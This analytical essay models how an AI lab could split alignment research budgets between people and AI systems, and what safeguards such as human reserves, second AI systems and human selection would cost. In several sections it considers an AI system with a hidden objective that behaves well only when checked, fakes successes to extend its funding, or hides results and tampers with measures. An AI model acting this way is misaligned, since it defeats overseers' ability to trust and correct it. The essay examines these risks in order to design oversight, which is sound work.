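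*The Future of AI Is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino, 2026) draws on decades of research in complex systems, the philosophy of science and organisational behaviour to make a broader case for diverse groups of AI agents. There is some evidence that such groups can do original work. In *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026), agents from different model families chose their own directions in mathematics and obtained new results on five problems. But the published results don't show whether agents from a single family would have done as well, and a proof is far easier to check than a safety result.

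### The cost when one system is best

If one AI system has better taste than the others, giving them part of the budget lowers the average quality of the work. Under constant returns,

loss = share given to other systems × (best system's taste multiplier − the others' average multiplier)

Suppose the best system's multiplier is 2.3 and the others average 1.5. Giving the others 20 percent of the budget loses 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, which is 7 percent of what the best system would have produced with the whole budget. Dividing the budget equally among five systems gives the others 80 percent and loses 28 percent.

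This assumes that the laboratory knows which system is best. If it picks the wrong one of two systems with these multipliers, it loses 35 percent. An even split limits the loss to 17 percent but, as with the split between human and AI choices, does no better on average than choosing one by coin toss.

Averaging in a weak judge's scores can also make the result worse than using the better judge alone. With an error correlation of 0.6, the simple average of two judges beats the better judge only if the weaker judge's typical error is less than about 23 percent larger than the better judge's. If the errors are independent, it can be up to 73 percent larger. Adding more systems to a panel is therefore least useful when they are weaker than the best one and make similar errors. The majority vote on Colombian law seems to have had both problems.

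Wider coverage can outweigh the drawbacks of separate budgets if returns diminish. Suppose output grows with the square root of funding and two systems have separate agendas. The best system produces 2.3 with the whole budget, and giving 30 percent of the budget to the weaker system raises the total to 2.75. But if the best system could find a second agenda as good as its first, it would produce 3.25 by funding both itself. Giving the weaker system a share is therefore justified only if it funds worthwhile directions that the best system would leave out.

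That condition can also be used to estimate how often the other systems must succeed. Say that giving them 20 percent of the budget loses 0.16 a year, and that a discovery the best system would have missed is worth 5, or about two years of that system's output. The other systems then need to make such a discovery in slightly more than 3 percent of years. That rate should be easy to reach if the systems think differently and people can recognise the discovery. If the other systems mostly propose what the best one would have funded anyway, they may never reach it.

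A laboratory can limit the loss from weaker judgement by letting the other systems pursue only directions missing from the best system's list. It can also give several copies of the best system different papers to start from, which widens the search without using a weaker judge. Using copies seems better when the aim is to cover more questions. It does little against a blind spot or a hidden objective in the best system, so a laboratory worried about those has a reason to use a different system despite its weaker judgement.

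## Finding out whose directions do better

A laboratory that divides its research budget between people and AI systems can use the split to find out which side chooses better research directions. It needs a fair comparison, many results and a dependable way to tell good results from bad ones. All three are hard to get in alignment research, but the laboratory may still learn enough to move part of its budget from one side to the other.

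### A fair comparison

People and the AI system should start from the same brief and write their lists of directions separately, so that neither can borrow from the other. The laboratory then funds each side's top choices. If a direction appears on both lists, the laboratory can fund it but should leave it out of the comparison, because its success would count equally for both sides.

Before work starts, each side registers what it expects to find and how likely it thinks success is, as the agents did in Kanke's test. Someone else should decide what counts as success, since a side that sets its own threshold can set a low one. Each direction gets the same compute and time, and the people or agents who carry it out are chosen at random. Otherwise, AI-chosen directions might do better only because the system that proposed them also ran the experiments and knew what it had in mind.

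Graders then score the results without knowing who chose each direction. An editor should first rewrite all the reports in one format, because style can reveal the author. The laboratory can check whether the blinding worked by asking graders to guess who chose each direction.

The laboratory should also decide in advance how many results to wait for. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, warned that an experimenter who keeps collecting data until a result is statistically significant is sure to get one eventually, even if there is no real difference. Checking after each of ten equal batches, with the usual 5 percent error rate each time, gives about a 19 percent chance of a false alarm.

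### How many projects it takes

If p and q are the two sides' true success rates, a standard approximation gives

projects in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of announcing a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, or an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For success rates of 60 and 50 percent, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 385, and a slightly more exact version gives 388.

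| True success rates | Projects needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | about 1,560 |
| 60% and 50% | nearly 390 |
| 70% and 50% | about 90 |
| 80% and 50% | about 40 |

No laboratory is likely to fund 390 alignment agendas from each side. With 20 from each and true success rates of 60 and 50 percent, the worse side would have more successes about one time in five, and the two would tie about one time in ten.

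The requirement is easier to meet if the laboratory only wants to choose the better side, not prove that it is better. Manski criticises the use of hypothesis tests for such decisions because they treat the two possible mistakes unequally and ignore how much harm each would do. With 50 projects from each side, the side with the 60 percent success rate would have more successes about 82 percent of the time, and with 100 it would do so about 91 percent of the time. If the sides are almost equally good, choosing the wrong one does little harm.

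Comparing forecasts with results can also take fewer projects than comparing results alone. With only 43 projects, Si and colleagues could not settle whether AI or human ideas turned out better, but they showed clearly that the AI ideas fell further short of their initial ratings. They credit this to comparing each idea's later ratings with its own earlier ones. The change was also large enough to help. On effectiveness, the AI ideas went from 1.17 points ahead of the human ideas before the work to 0.65 points behind afterwards. A laboratory could use this method to find out whose ideas fall further short of their forecasts, though that side might still have the better directions.

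### Rare successes

Success rates are a poor measure of value if a few discoveries matter far more than the rest. Suppose that only major discoveries count, and that 4 percent of AI-chosen directions lead to one, compared with 2 percent of human-chosen directions. The AI system is twice as good at choosing directions, but detecting the difference takes about 1,140 projects in each group. With 20 projects in each group, there is a 30 percent chance that none of them leads to a major discovery.

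A comparison of success rates can even favour the side whose directions are worth less on average. If 60 percent of AI-chosen directions succeed and each success is worth 1, the average direction is worth 0.6. Human-chosen directions might succeed half the time, with 49 percent of all directions worth 1 and 1 percent worth 50, for an average of 0.99. In a trial with 100 directions from each side, the humans would have a 37 percent chance of having no large success, and would then probably look worse even on average value. This is a concern with AI systems because the agents in Kanke's test favoured experiments that were likely to come out as planned.

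### What cheap pilots can change

AI agents can make large samples affordable. A run in Jaffe and Sherburn's test of experiment design cost about $282, so 780 pilots at that price would cost about $220,000. The laboratory could finish them in weeks if it had enough chips.

But a pilot shows only whether a direction looks promising early on. Suppose good directions pass their pilots 70 percent of the time and bad ones 40 percent. If 60 percent of AI-chosen directions and 50 percent of human-chosen ones are good, then 58 percent of the AI-chosen directions and 55 percent of the human-chosen ones will pass. The ten-point difference in how many directions are good becomes a three-point difference in how many pass, and detecting that takes about 4,300 pilots in each group.

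The laboratory might be able to pay for that many pilots but could still draw the wrong conclusion. The same three-point difference would appear if both sides were equally good and the AI system's bad directions passed 46 percent of the time instead of 40. A system that has learned what graders like could easily have such an advantage. Running more pilots would measure the difference more precisely but would not show what caused it.

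Pilots of the same agenda also tend to succeed or fail together. If 388 pilots come from 20 agendas and outcomes within an agenda have a correlation of 0.3, they provide about as much information as 60 independent pilots. Cheap pilots therefore help most when they cover many agendas and when somebody has checked that passing a pilot predicts later success.

### Why alignment is a hard case

The most important outcome in alignment is whether a powerful system will behave as intended, but researchers have to set their next budget before they can observe it. Manski describes a similar problem in medicine, where trials of heart treatments may measure cholesterol because heart attacks take too long to occur. Doctors can follow patients for longer to check whether the cholesterol results predicted heart attacks, but alignment researchers have no past superhuman systems to show which tests predicted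 good behaviour.

Graders can also bias the comparison if they share the taste being tested. Some may favour an AI system trained on the approval of people like them, while others may favour the human directions because they work closely with the people who chose them. The laboratory can use graders who neither proposed directions nor provided feedback for training. It can also ask narrower questions, such as whether an independent team got the same result, though a reproducible result may still be unimportant.

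Slow agendas also cause trouble because the AI system that chose them may be obsolete before the results arrive. A two-year trial of one model is weak evidence about its successor, so the laboratory may always be learning about a system it no longer uses.

Results also depend on execution. With the random draw, neither side gets better teams on average, but a good direction can still fail if a weak team pursues it. If agents run short experiments well but do theory badly, the side that proposes more short experiments has an advantage even with equal resources.

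Finally, good performance with small budgets may not continue when the stakes rise. An AI system with a hidden objective could choose well throughout the trial, then start steering research toward that objective once it controls larger budgets. If 300 pilots included no harmful choices, we could normally conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate of such choices is below 1 percent. But this estimate applies to later choices only if the system keeps choosing the same way.

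### Moving the budget as results arrive

A laboratory can move money before a trial ends. Robbins described the basic version of this problem, now called a two-armed bandit. A player has two coins with unknown chances of heads, chooses one before each toss, and wins $1 for each head. The player wants to find the better coin without tossing the worse one too often.

One simple rule for choosing between two coins is to keep the same coin after heads and switch after tails. If heads pays a dollar and the coins land heads 60 and 50 percent of the time, this rule earns 55.6 cents a toss in the long run, hardly more than the 55 cents from alternating. A laboratory that moved its budget in response to each success or failure would gain similarly little.

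Robbins's better rule reserves a fixed schedule of tosses for each coin and otherwise uses the coin with the higher average so far. The reserved tosses become rarer but never stop, and the average winnings approach those of the better coin. This suggests always keeping a small share for the side that is behind, which might otherwise never recover from early bad luck. However, the rule requires that the player can see the payoffs, that the chances never change and that there are very many tosses. A laboratory completes few research agendas, and each new AI model changes the chances.

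Delays are manageable in theory. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) shows that a standard bandit method keeps its guarantee when results arrive late, apart from an added penalty that depends on the delay. The penalty matters little over thousands of rounds, but a laboratory with two-year agendas gets only three rounds in six years.

*Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (2021) also allows for results that never arrive, which is common in research because people often don't write up failures. If half of human-chosen directions succeed but half of the failures go unreported, the apparent success rate is 67 percent. AI-chosen directions that succeed 60 percent of the time would look worse if agents reported every failure. The laboratory should therefore count every direction it funded, including those without a report.

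Moving the budget quickly also slows learning. With an even split, detecting the difference between rates of 60 and 50 percent takes about 770 projects in total. If 90 percent of projects come from the AI system, it takes about 2,170, because results from human-chosen projects arrive so slowly. *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice* (Kasy and Sautmann, 2021) offers a design in several waves for picking the best option at the end, whereas bandit methods are meant to produce good results during the trial. The design in waves suits a laboratory that will use the answer for years, while one that expects to replace its AI system soon has more reason to care about results during the trial.

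Under Manski's adaptive version of minimax regret, the planner instead updates the best and worst cases for the new option each year and recalculates its share. In the earlier school example, pupils under existing policy complete 2.7 grades on average. The average for the new programme could initially be anywhere from 0 to 4, so the programme gets (4 − 2.7)/4, or 32.5 percent of pupils. After a year, 90 percent of its pupils have completed a grade, so the average must be between 0.9 and 3.9. This raises the share to (3.9 − 2.7)/(3.9 − 0.9), or 40 percent. After four years the average is known to be 3.1, so every pupil joins the programme.

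The method treats each year's pupils as well as current knowledge allows, and Manski presents it as an alternative to choosing all or nothing. But it works so well because every completed grade permanently rules out some possibilities, which a promising alignment result seldom does. If the worst case is that AI-chosen research will mislead other teams, twenty well-received papers do not rule it out, so the AI system's share should hardly change.

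### Learning without seeing the outcome

Partial monitoring is a branch of decision theory for problems in which the learner never sees how well its choices turned out. Research on it began with a 1999 paper by Rustichini. In *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018) describe a learner that chooses an action and receives a signal in each round. The learner knows in advance what signal and loss each possible outcome would produce, but it doesn't know which outcome occurred.

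In their example, an email filter labels each message as spam or not spam and never finds out if it was right. It can also answer "don't know", which carries a fixed penalty but reveals whether the message was spam. If that penalty is at most half the penalty for a mistake, the filter can learn efficiently. If it is higher, the filter learns more slowly. Without the "don't know" option, the filter gets the same signal whatever it does and cannot learn at all.

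Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that every such problem with finitely many actions and outcomes falls into one of four classes. Over n rounds, the worst-case regret is zero in trivial problems, grows roughly with √n in easy ones and with n^(2/3) in hard ones, and grows in proportion to n in hopeless ones. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the regret is about 100 for an easy problem, 460 for a hard one and 10,000 for a hopeless one.

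If a laboratory's graders give the same scores to sound and unsound work, its problem is hopeless unless it pays for a better signal. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2023), in *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making*, give the example of a seller who can find out whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it, after which nobody will buy it. A laboratory could similarly audit a random sample of finished directions, perhaps spending as much on repeating a result and trying to refute it as it spent on producing it.

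The laboratory could compare human and AI choices without auditing everything or putting an absolute value on any direction. According to *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026), a learner has to infer only the differences between its actions' losses, and in some problems it can infer them from the signals that other actions produce. In the laboratory's case, audits could provide those signals.

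But the learner must know how signals relate to value, and nobody knows this for alignment agendas. Deciding what a passed honesty test implies about a powerful system is itself hard to supervise. Audits can reliably uncover faulty code, invented data and results that do not replicate, but they are much less reliable at showing whether a sound result was worth pursuing.

### Delegating to a biased expert

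An AI system may know more than the laboratory about a direction's prospects but also favour that direction too much. *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation* (Guo, 2016) models this with an agent who knows more than the principal but also values successes more, and so wants to keep experimenting for longer.

Suppose a good direction produces a success every two years on average, a bad one never does, and both sides discount the future by 10 percent a year. Compared with what the money would earn elsewhere, a good direction is worth twice as much to the laboratory and four times as much to the AI system. If both initially believe there is a 50 percent chance that the direction is good, the laboratory would give up after about 3.6 years without a success, and the AI system after about 5.8.

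Guo shows that, under certain conditions, the laboratory does best with a sliding deadline. The agent can decide freely until the deadline, each success extends it, and funding ends once it passes. Less promising projects then run too long and the most promising ones stop too early, but the laboratory still benefits from what the agent knows.

A laboratory could easily use this rule for individual agendas. An AI-chosen agenda might get 18 months, with another 12 for every result that auditors confirm. In the model, everyone can see successes, and the agent's only bias is wanting to continue for too long. If the AI system can produce results that only look like successes, it can keep extending its own deadline. And if it is steering research towards a hidden objective, a deadline limits how long each agenda lasts but not which agendas it picks.

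### Trusting judgement that nobody can check

These models can't supply a reliable measure of success, so some researchers have looked for other reasons to trust AI judgement. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith would start with work that people can check by experiment or formal proof. Carlsmith thinks much alignment research resembles biology or physics in this respect, and that people judge such work fairly well. They have a much weaker record with what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as threat models and overall strategies, which they can evaluate only by thinking and arguing.

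AI researchers that had proved themselves on checkable work would then run many experiments on how to evaluate work that people can't check. For example, a developer could keep recent string theory results out of an AI system's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the system to reproduce them. Experimenters could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure how much AI assistance helps people find them. Or they could train a system on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check, which would give evidence about how it would do on problems that nobody can check.

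This only works if the system's honesty and effort on checkable work carry over to work that nobody can check. A scheming system could behave well only when it expected to be checked, and Carlsmith accepts that behavioural tests alone would not settle whether it was doing so. The first stage could also automate empirical projects without showing who should choose them, because Carlsmith counts prioritising between such projects as a use of conceptual research.

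In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to*, Clymer proposes training AI systems to seek the truth and report it honestly. Graders would score how well a system updates on evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties, without having to know the right answer. To reduce bias, they would use questions on which they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. Several systems trained in slightly different ways would then debate important questions and give a combined answer.

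Clymer says a laboratory should defer to the systems if they would reach better conclusions than people. For this to work, the systems' good habits of reasoning must carry over from questions that are easy to grade to ones that are hard to grade, and the systems must keep making a real effort as the questions become more complex. Clymer says the proposal fails if the systems are seriously misaligned, for example if their main goal is approval.

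Commenters on the post raised two good objections. One is that training a system to look earnest will produce a system that looks earnest, whatever its actual aims. The other is that a system can probably distinguish original research from work that people know how to grade, unless developers withhold so much knowledge that the system becomes less useful. Another commenter guessed that cheap, fast AI systems with no interesting ideas of their own could still speed up safety work five- to tenfold. If so, a laboratory could gain a great deal before trusting any of them to set research direction.

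Past literature offers a third kind of evidence. Clymer suggests withholding the alignment research of 2020 to 2025 from AI systems and seeing how much of it they can rediscover. To test research taste, a laboratory could ask a system trained only on earlier work which directions it would fund, then compare its answers with what happened. These tests would be informative only if success on questions that people have since answered carries over to questions that are still open.

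The main objection to this test is that the literature covers only the directions people pursued. If the system prefers one that nobody tried, the literature can't show whether it was right. The test therefore rewards agreeing with the field, even where the field was wrong. Alignment is also a young subject with few settled answers, and training a separate model on older data is expensive.

Carlsmith's approach seems the most useful for setting budgets, because its early stages are valuable even if trust never extends to uncheckable work. Tests on past literature are a good way to reject systems with poor judgement, but passing them is a weak reason to give a system control.

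### A rule for changing the AI's share

A laboratory could combine these ideas by moving between fixed shares at planned reviews. The percentages below are only an example, but choosing percentages in advance makes it harder to justify raising them after a few impressive results.

| AI's share | Evidence needed to reach it |
|---|---|
| 10% | People can stop any direction, and auditors can repeat its experiments |
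| 25% | AI-chosen directions score higher in two reviews in a row, each covering 50 new directions from each side |
| 50% | The same again, and audits find that the scores predict which results hold up |
| 75% | The same again, and auditors catch at least nine in ten flaws that colleagues deliberately planted in AI-chosen work |

Requiring the AI side to lead in two consecutive reviews prevents most mistakes caused by luck. If its true success rate were 50 percent and the humans' were 60, it would lead in a single review about 13 percent of the time, but in two consecutive reviews only about 2 percent. The planted flaws guard against deliberate steering, but they test only whether auditors can find flaws in the work, so a laboratory that still suspects a hidden objective should stop at 50 percent.

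The AI's share should fall by one step if human-chosen directions do better in two reviews in a row. Manski sees no inherent reason to treat wrongly favouring a new option as worse than wrongly rejecting it, and that seems right for ordinary mistakes. Deception is different because it makes the whole record unreliable. If an audit finds that the system hid a result or tampered with a measure, its share should return to 10 percent at once, or to zero if auditors cannot tell how extensive the deception is. A new model should start one step below its predecessor, and increases should stop whenever the graders' scores no longer match the audits.

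A laboratory could complete several reviews of this size in a year for pilots and short projects. For year-long alignment agendas, a single review would take five years if each side contributed ten agendas a year. Reviews of 20 would be faster, but in the 60-to-50 example they would favour the better side only about 68 percent of the time. The laboratory should therefore keep a separate share for year-long agendas, and leave it at 10 percent until audits show that pilot results predict the results of longer work.

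## The combined cost as AI taste improves

A cautious laboratory might reserve part of its research budget for people to direct, divide the rest between two AI systems, and have people select among the systems' proposals. If the best AI system chooses research better than people do, each safeguard lowers the quality of the research chosen. The combined loss is smaller than the sum of the separate losses, because the reserve leaves less AI-directed work for the other two safeguards to affect.

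### Three safeguards on one budget

Suppose that human-chosen research yields 1 per unit of budget, the best AI system's choices yield 2.3 and a second system's yield 1.68. The AI figures are the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 in Jaffe and Sherburn's test of experiment design, so they only illustrate what AI-chosen agendas might be worth. (Both models come from Anthropic. A laboratory worried about shared blind spots would want a second system from another developer.)

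Full delegation to the best system yields 2.3. The safeguards lower this in three steps:

1. A 20 percent human reserve leaves 0.8 × 2.3 + 0.2, or 2.04.
2. Giving the second system 30 percent of the AI share lowers the average value of AI-chosen work to 2.11, and the total to 1.89.
3. If human selection loses 10 percent of the AI share's value, the total falls to 1.72, a quarter below full delegation.

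The 10 percent is an assumption. With the selection accuracies used earlier, people lose about 16 percent when they choose from ten unfiltered proposals, and about 4 percent when the AI system has already filtered the list.

| Safeguard | Loss at 2.3 and 1.68 | Loss if both AI figures double | Loss with no limit on AI taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% human reserve alone | 11% | 16% | 20% |
| Second AI system alone | 8% | 8% | 8% |
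| Human selection alone | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| All three | 25% | 29% | 34% |

If the second system keeps pace with the best one, whose taste multiplier is m, the combined result is

value = 0.66m + 0.2

loss as a share of full delegation = 0.34 − 0.2/m

The human reserve produces the 0.2, which offsets part of the loss. Because the 0.2 stays fixed while everything else grows with m, the percentage loss rises toward 34 percent. The absolute loss grows without limit, from 0.58 at m = 2.3 to 1.36 at m = 4.6 and 7.6 at m = 23.

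Which figure matters depends on the laboratory's goal. If it needs a certain amount of safety research before it can deploy a system, better AI helps even with all the safeguards in place. At m = 4.6 the safeguarded laboratory produces 3.24, more than the 2.3 that full delegation produces today. But if it has to keep up with a rival that delegates everything, it will fall further behind in absolute terms every year.

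### Waiting for people

These figures leave out the time that selection takes. Suppose a research cycle lasts ten days, of which people spend one selecting a project and AI agents spend nine carrying it out. If the agents become ten times faster, the cycle takes 1.9 days. The whole process is then only 5.3 times faster, and it can never be more than ten times faster, even if the agents finish instantly. If people take a share h of the original cycle and the rest becomes k times faster,

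speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

A tenfold speed-up is plausible. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI may already be making research labour at Anthropic about ten times as fast, though the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. The estimate starts from METR's finding that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Models improve through more training compute as well as better algorithms, so algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than that, perhaps two- to threefold. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that figure, or four- to ninefold, and by somewhat more once researchers have used up the easiest ideas.

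Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies the same kind of limit to programming. If other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise total output only by a limited amount. A reader calculated that if other work used to take half of the time, faster coding could at most double output.

Research also depends on chips, so slowing the labour reduces progress by a smaller proportion. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In that model, cutting the speed-up of labour from 10-fold to 5.3-fold lowers progress by about 30 percent rather than 47 percent, provided the chips stay in use while people decide.

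People could also use AI to review proposals faster. But if they rely on an AI system's summary of each proposal's merits, their selection depends on the AI judgement they were supposed to check.

A better way to save time is to choose whole programmes. Suppose people spend three days choosing a programme of ten projects, instead of one day choosing each project. The table shows how long the ten projects take when run one after another.

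| Speed of the agents | People select each project | People select the programme | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 days | 93 days | 90 days |
| 10 times faster | 19 days | 12 days | 9 days |
| 100 times faster | 10.9 days | 3.9 days | 0.9 days |

People then get three days for each decision instead of one, and they decide which questions matter rather than which experiment comes next. The drawback is that agents choose the individual projects, and a bad programme can use ten projects' worth of compute before anyone reconsiders it. Faster agents reduce the time lost to such a mistake, but not the compute.

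Waiting does less harm when projects don't depend on one another, because the agents can work on other projects that people have already approved. The number of reviewers then limits how fast the agents can work. At a hundred times the original speed, a team of agents finishes a project every 0.09 days, so one team would need about eleven reviewers to keep it supplied with approved projects.

### How fast taste is improving

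Jaffe and Sherburn's test, TasteVal, provides the best measured trend in one part of research taste. Until December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months. Since the release of GPT-5.2 that month, it has doubled every 3.0 months (95 percent confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0). Final performance has doubled every 14.6 months (8.4 to 29.8) since 2023, with no statistically significant change in pace.

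Both measures can come from the same pair of runs. Suppose a model matches an expert's final score in half the time, and by the end of its run has improved on a weak starting solution 1.5 times as much as the expert did. Then its compute multiplier is 2 and its performance multiplier is 1.5.

The compute multiplier and the final score can grow at very different rates because scores usually rise quickly at first and then level off. Once the curve is nearly flat, a slightly better series of experiments can pass the expert's final score many hours earlier, yet finish only a little higher. If scores grew with the fifth root of compute, doubling the compute multiplier would raise the final score by only 15 percent. Doubling the score would take five doublings of the multiplier, or 15 months at the recent pace. That is close to the measured figure, but the flattening curve can't be the whole explanation,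 since the multiplier took 14 months to double before December 2025.

The percentage a laboratory expects to lose depends little on which trend it uses, but the absolute loss varies widely. Starting from 2.3, a taste multiplier that doubled every 3.0 months would reach about 37 in a year, and one that doubled every 14.6 months would reach about 4.1. With all three safeguards, the laboratory would lose 33 percent of the multiplier (about 12) in the first case and 29 percent (about 1.2) in the second.

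The trend matters more when the laboratory measures the effect of its safeguards as a delay. The safeguarded laboratory would never be more than about 1.8 months behind one that delegated everything if the doubling time were 3.0 months, but it could be almost nine months behind if the doubling time were 14.6 months.

Neither trend measures how well AI systems choose research agendas, because in both cases someone else picked the problem and wrote the scoring rule. A model can halve the compute needed to answer a question even if the question isn't worth answering. Jaffe and Sherburn accept that their extrapolations are upper bounds if problem selection improves more slowly than what they measured.

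Some evidence suggests that different parts of taste improve at different rates. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from written descriptions and earlier results. The models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess, which repeats the last score, and the limit set by random noise. On the current trend, they would not close 90 percent of it until October 2030. Hiding the metric did not clearly change the trend. It cut the multipliers of an older and a newer model by similar proportions, though on only four problems.

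### Taste in forecasts of AI progress

Research taste is central to the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will automate AI research and reach superintelligence (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025). The model first predicts when AI will be able to do all of a leading company's coding. After that, further improvements in coding help less and less, because the company doesn't have enough compute to run all the experiments it could code. Progress then depends mainly on taste, which in this model includes setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable.

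AI systems with better taste could find better algorithms, which would produce systems with better taste still. But good ideas also become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh this, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even without more compute or better coding. The forecasters call this a taste-only singularity. It occurred in 38 percent of simulations in the December 2025 version of their model. But with median settings, taste alone would make each doubling take 20 percent longer than the one before.

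Small differences in this ratio have large effects. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 30 percent less time, all the doublings, however many, fit within 40 months. If each takes 20 percent longer, the first four alone take more than five years. (Real progress would eventually reach physical limits.)

Jaffe and Sherburn put their own estimate of how fast taste improves into the model. They started from settings that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, chose in August 2026. That month, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines than before. Kokotajlo's settings had taste doubling about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, while TasteVal's recent trend implies a doubling every 4.6 points. Switching to the TasteVal figure raised the chance of a taste-only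 singularity from 51 to 88 percent and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that the recent trend will continue, that it applies at the much larger scale of a leading laboratory, and that the unmeasured parts of taste improve just as fast. The last assumption seems the weakest, since the model's definition of taste includes setting research directions, which TasteVal doesn't test.

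The model also assumes nearly full delegation, because AI systems replace any researcher whose taste is worse than theirs. It has no human reserve and doesn't allow for people and AI systems noticing different things.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher, meaning a system that a company would rather rely on than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They expected it to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. In August, even Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of the group, had given a 50 percent chance of this happening before 2029. They moved their forecasts earlier because of METR's estimate of how much AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research.

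### When early research shapes later research

An early loss grows if research makes later research faster. In the earlier example of a field whose capability doubles every year, all three safeguards together would slow that growth by 25 percent. After five years, the field would have improved about 13-fold instead of 32-fold, and it would reach the 32-fold improvement about 20 months late.

Early mistakes grow in the same way. Suppose research output doubles every year, so four years of full delegation produce 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units of work. If the AI system adopts a flawed test of honesty at the start, half of all the work depends on it, and nobody notices for four years, then 7.5 of those units are wasted.

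If a 20 percent human reserve reduced each year's output without changing the doubling time, total output would fall to 13.3. But if people working on their own agendas exposed the flaw after two years, only 1.3 would be wasted. The reserve is then worth having if the chance of such a flaw is above about 27 percent. With all three safeguards, total output falls to 11.2, and the chance of a flaw would have to be above 59 percent to justify them. Adding the other two therefore makes sense only if they catch flaws that the reserve would miss, catch them sooner, or prevent something worse than wasted work.

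Keeping people involved could also determine whether progress sustains itself. Jaffe and Sherburn tried their estimate in an economic model of self-improving AI by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, progress becomes self-sustaining over most of the model's plausible range. If a third of spending still goes to human researchers, progress becomes self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 percent of spending. A human reserve run by AI agents would have a smaller effect, because it wouldn't pay for much human labour. Anyone worried about runaway progress in capabilities research would count the slowdown as a benefit.

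### When only the safety team hedges

A company may let AI direct its capabilities research, where results are easy to check, and keep the safeguards for its safety research. That is reasonable if AI taste is much better in capabilities research than in safety research. The gap could widen, because tests of taste are easier to build on crisp metrics than on human preferences, as Baig or a co-author pointed out. Developers may therefore find it easier to train taste for capabilities work.

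The danger is that capabilities will improve faster than people learn to make them safe. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, reports that the company's scores on a combined benchmark index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, while Tadepalli puts the share below half after allowing for growth in research compute.

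Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from compounding. METR also warns that the speed-up may be limited to well-specified tasks, which would exclude much of alignment research.

Suppose capabilities research now moves at twice its former speed, and safety research could do the same under full delegation. With all three safeguards, safety research would move at about 1.5 times its former speed. After three years, it would have made 4.5 years' worth of progress at the old rate, against 6 for capabilities. If AI didn't speed up safety research at all, it would have made only 3. In this example, making AI useful for safety research would close half of that three-year gap with the safeguards in place, and dropping them would close the rest.

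A company could also offset the research lost to the safeguards by giving its safety team more compute. Under constant returns, the team needs 34 percent more to match what full delegation would produce, and never more than about 51 percent more. By Anthropic's figures, safety used about 6 percent of its research compute during one week in July. If that is typical, raising the share to 8 percent would cover the loss now, and 9 percent would cover it however good AI taste becomes. But extra compute can't make up for days spent waiting for reviewers. Outsiders also can't tell whether 6 percent is typical, because Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion, as Bot Mutiny reports.

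Slowing capabilities research would narrow the gap too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to do so in September, while METR's assessment was under way.

### Which safeguard becomes too expensive first

At the multipliers used here, each of the three safeguards costs between 8 and 11 percent. Which one becomes too costly first depends on what improves.

If agents get much faster and each project depends on the last, having people select single projects will hold back a growing share of the research. In the ten-day cycle, waiting for people initially loses 10 percent of the projects that agents could otherwise finish. The loss rises to 53 percent when the agents are ten times faster and to 92 percent when they are a hundred times faster. If people select programmes of ten projects instead, the losses are 3, 25 and 77 percent. Each decision would have to cover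 more and more work to keep the losses low, so people would gradually move from choosing projects to setting broad aims.

Selection also loses more value if AI systems become better judges of proposals and people don't. With ten unfiltered proposals, the loss rises from 16 percent at an AI selection accuracy of 0.6 to about 30 percent at perfect accuracy.

The second AI system becomes the next problem if it falls behind. If the best system's multiplier rises to 9.2 and the second system's stays at 1.68, giving the second system 30 percent of the budget loses about 25 percent of the value, compared with 18 percent for the human reserve. If the second system keeps pace, the loss stays at 8 percent, and the system may make up for that by finding directions that the best one misses.

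The reserve is usually the last safeguard to slow research too much, because it can never reduce progress by more than its 20 percent share and the rest of the research doesn't have to wait for it. But the order reverses for slow work. If an agenda takes a year because of long training runs that AI can't shorten, two weeks of selection add only about 4 percent to the time. The reserve could then reduce progress more than any other safeguard, particularly if people carry out its projects themselves, when the loss could be almost the full 20 percent.

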